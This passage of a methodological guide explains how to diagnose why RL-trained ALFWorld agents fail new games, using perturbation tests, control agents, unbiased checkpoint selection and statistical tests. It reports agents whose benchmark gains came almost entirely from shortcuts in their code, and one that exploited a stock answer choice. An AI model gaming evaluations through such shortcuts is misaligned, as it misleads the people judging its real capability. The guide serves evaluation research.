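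All five rewritten agents solved all 50 games. Ding and colleagues also report near-perfect success on new games, including task types and rooms missing from the 50. However, they mark one of the five as worse on new games than before its rewrite. Opus may have already known ALFWorld, which would explain how its recipes covered task types missing from the 50 games. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have similar knowledge from its pretraining.

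Ding and colleagues then disabled each shortcut they had found in the code and measured how much success fell. They attribute 98% of the five agents' gains on the 50 games to such shortcuts. Nobody can simply delete a shortcut from a trained model's weights, so the equivalent test is to change the information the shortcut relies on, as in step 3.

The team will also be tempted to use the curves to pick the checkpoint that does best in new rooms, but doing so biases that checkpoint's score upward. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 90%. On 134 games, each measured rate has a standard error of 2.6 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 94% on average. Checkpoints from one run often fail the same games, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

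The team should therefore choose the checkpoint using other games. *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language* (2022), which uses data from *ALFRED* (2019), selected models on known rooms and kept the new rooms for testing. *EnactOpt* (2026) used 30 validation games for selection and kept all 274 of ALFWorld's seen and unseen games for testing. ALFRED's training data cover 108 rooms, so a team could also set some aside before training and use them to select the checkpoint. This is less likely to favor a checkpoint that relies on familiar layouts.

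Selecting an agent by its score on a separate validation set doesn't guarantee better test performance. In 16 of Ding and colleagues' settings, selecting by validation score instead of the score on the original games raised test success in 10 and lowered it in 6. With either method, the final test score is unbiased as long as the team hasn't used the test games to select the agent.

### Step 3: One change at a time

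Unmodified episodes can provide some evidence of shortcut learning. Yang and colleagues wrote down in advance the shortcut they suspected, choosing a command that names an object or place in the task. A program then sorted the steps of expert ALFWorld episodes by whether this rule gives the right answer. Jev, the model that picks commands without writing any reasoning, was correct at 99% of the steps where the rule works and 36% of those where it fails.

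If most of the agent's wrong choices are the ones the rule predicts, the rule is a good explanation for them, but if they are spread over other commands, the steps may just be difficult. When Yang and colleagues' program showed Jev what each command would lead to, its accuracy on the misleading steps rose from 36% to 79%, so it could handle most of them with that information.

Sorting whole tasks by whether they contain the suspected shortcut can be just as informative. On a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, one of Ding and colleagues' rewritten agents correctly answered all 53 questions that included a particular stock answer choice, which was correct whenever it appeared. The agent correctly answered only 22 of the other 71 questions (31%), so its overall score of 60% doesn't reflect its accuracy on either group.

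The team then changes the agent's inputs one at a time, each with its own control:

- **Observation and action list.** Change one fact in the observation, then in the list, then in both. As a control, add an unrelated object. Don't delete the list, because the agent also needs it to spell the names.
- **Task description.** Keep the state and history, and substitute a task that makes the old action wrong. As a control, substitute another task for which the old action is still right. Otherwise, an agent that reacts erratically to any new description could look attentive.
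- **Reasoning.** Test whether a piece of reasoning can be matched to the input it came from, then insert reasoning from a different situation and see whether the action changes. As a control, insert another piece of reasoning written for the same situation.

In *EVOKE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a useful procedure for finding replacement tasks, although they use it for training. A language model proposes new goals for a state the agent has reached. A program sets up each goal in the environment and keeps it only if it fits the scene and the agent hasn't already achieved it. They then execute the candidate actions to see what each one does, instead of guessing which is right.

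The untrained model should go through the same tests, because a trained agent's weakness may predate training. In LOOKOUT, GiGPO training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responsiveness to edits of both the observation and the list from 0.32 to 0.69. Its weakness in responding to failure reports was already present before training, when its responsiveness to them was only 0.01.

Tests on single steps show which information affects an action but not how much a mistake hurts performance over the whole game, so the team should also run complete episodes under the same changes.

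### Step 4: A control agent trained on perturbed games

An agent may fail an altered game because it can't use the relevant information, or because its training never gave it a reason to. Chen and Chen propose a control agent that would distinguish these explanations, but they leave the experiment to future work.

A fair test would continue training two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one on a mixture of normal and perturbed games and the other on normal games only. The second copy shows how much extra practice helps by itself. If only the first copy learns to handle the perturbations, the original agent probably failed because it lacked exposure to them.

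The perturbations have to vary, or the control agent can learn another shortcut that doesn't require checking anything. For example, it can learn to ignore the action list if the list always contains false entries, or to do everything twice if every action fails the first time. The team should therefore perturb only some of the games and reserve one kind of change for the final test, such as a failure message with new wording.

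A control agent that doesn't improve is harder to interpret. GRPO gets no reward signal from a group in which every episode fails, so the games may have been too hard to learn from. In that case, the team can make the perturbations rarer at first or add supervised examples. If the agent still fails after training on many groups that contain both successes and failures, it is more likely that the agent can't use the information, at least with that model and training method.

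Even if the control agent succeeds, the original agent will still fail when conditions change. The control agent's success suggests that more varied training would help, without the need for a larger model.

### Matching results to causes

| Likely cause | Pattern of results | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut use | High success in normal games, but the agent keeps its old action when an edit makes it wrong, and most errors are those that the suspected rule predicts | The agent does equally well where the rule gives the wrong answer, or its errors follow no pattern |
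| Lack of exposure | The agent fails perturbed games, but a copy that trained on some perturbations also handles new ones | The copy still fails after training with a mixture of successes and failures |
| Forgetting | The starting model solved tasks in another environment, and success there falls as training continues | The starting model did no better, or success returns when the prompt and action names match those used in training |
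| Interface mismatch | Success falls when only the wording or the action names change | The untrained model loses as much, or restoring the old interface doesn't help |
| Broken output format | Few outputs are valid commands, and success falls even in the training games | The share of valid commands hasn't changed |
| Reasoning collapse | The matching test scores close to chance, which is 12.5% with eight prompts | Reasoning still matches its input, or all the prompts in the batch call for the same reasoning |
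| Chance | The gap is within sampling error, or changes direction between training runs | A similar gap appears in new training runs and on new games |

The first causes to rule out are chance and a broken output format, because either can look like several of the others. More than one cause may apply. For example, GiGPO-7B ignores failure reports, which is consistent with both shortcut use and lack of exposure, and measuring how much each contributes would require a control agent.

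### Sampling error and paired tests

For an agent that solves a share *p* of *n* games, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 90% success on 134 games, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/134), or 5.1 points. This formula is unreliable for small samples. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The researchers recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that is more reliable near 0% and 100%. If an agent solves all 17 unseen Pick Two games, the simple formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 82% to 100%.

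Games that share a room aren't fully independent, which makes the margin wider still. *ALFRED*'s unseen validation set, from which ALFWorld's unseen games come, has only four rooms. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a standard correction for such cases, which multiplies the margin by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

*m* is the average number of games per room, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a room. With 134 games in four rooms, *m* is 33.5. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software project. If ρ were the same for ALFWorld's rooms, the margin would grow from 5.1 to about 7.5 points. That value is only an illustration, and four rooms are too few to estimate ρ well. When Qiu drew coding tasks from four projects and calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole projects, the intervals contained the true score only 82% of the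 time. The wider margin matters for claims about new rooms in general, not about these four.

Comparing two checkpoints game by game is more precise than comparing their separate margins of error, because some games are easy or hard for both. Miller (2024) recommends this method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For example, if the first checkpoint solves 122 games and the second solves 114, the analysis should use the difference on each game as well as the two totals.

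| | Second succeeds | Second fails |
|---|---|---|
| First succeeds | 108 | 14 |
| First fails | 6 | 6 |

Only the 20 games on which they disagree help to decide which is better. If the checkpoints were equally good, each of these games would be as likely to favor one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, is

$$p=2\sum_{k=14}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\frac{1}{2^{20}}\approx 0.12$$

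This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a lead of eight games, or 6 points, could easily be luck. The same lead with fewer disagreements would be stronger evidence, as a split of 9 to 1 gives a *p* of about 0.02.

A *p* of 0.12 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equally good either. The margin of error on their difference is about 6.5 points, so these results don't rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Before claiming that a change has no effect, a team should decide in advance the largest difference it would ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within that limit in both directions. If the true difference were 6 points and the checkpoints disagreed on 15% of games, a test would need about 325 games for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but ALFWorld's two validation sets have only 274 in total.

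Repeating each game reduces the error caused by the agent's random choices. In Miller's example, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, four attempts at each question halve the variance. The team should average the attempts at each game before calculating the error, because four attempts at 134 games aren't 536 independent results. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the agent's behavior and can make scores vary more between questions.

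Comparing every pair of ten checkpoints takes 45 tests. If the checkpoints were all equally good, a significance threshold of 0.05 would still produce about two false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) therefore recommends combining paired comparisons with a correction for the number of tests. Choosing one comparison in advance is simpler. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can do the calculations for paired and grouped results.

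### Several training runs

A paired test can show that one checkpoint is better than another, but not that the method used to train it is better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small *p* from two single runs doesn't establish a difference between methods. Training the same agent again with another random seed changes the order of the games and the actions it tries, so it can learn different habits.

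Published error bars don't always include this variation. Liu and colleagues calculated the error bars in *Agentic Critical Training* from three evaluations of each checkpoint. *My FAULT* (2026) reports results from three plays of each unseen ALFWorld game but only one training run per agent, so it presents the differences as point estimates and doesn't claim statistical significance.

The variation between training runs can be as large as the effects researchers look for. In the experiments on replaced task descriptions, supervised training had a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs. If two methods both vary this much, the difference between single, independent runs of each has a standard deviation of about 6.2 points.

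| Training runs per method | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 points | impossible to estimate from these runs |
| 3 | 3.6 points | about 10 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | about 6.4 points |

The margins are more than twice the standard errors because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. Three seeds per method are therefore enough to confirm a large effect, such as a control agent going from failing most perturbed games to solving most, but not a gain of 4 or 5 points. A team with a limited budget may learn more from training another seed than from testing the same checkpoint again.
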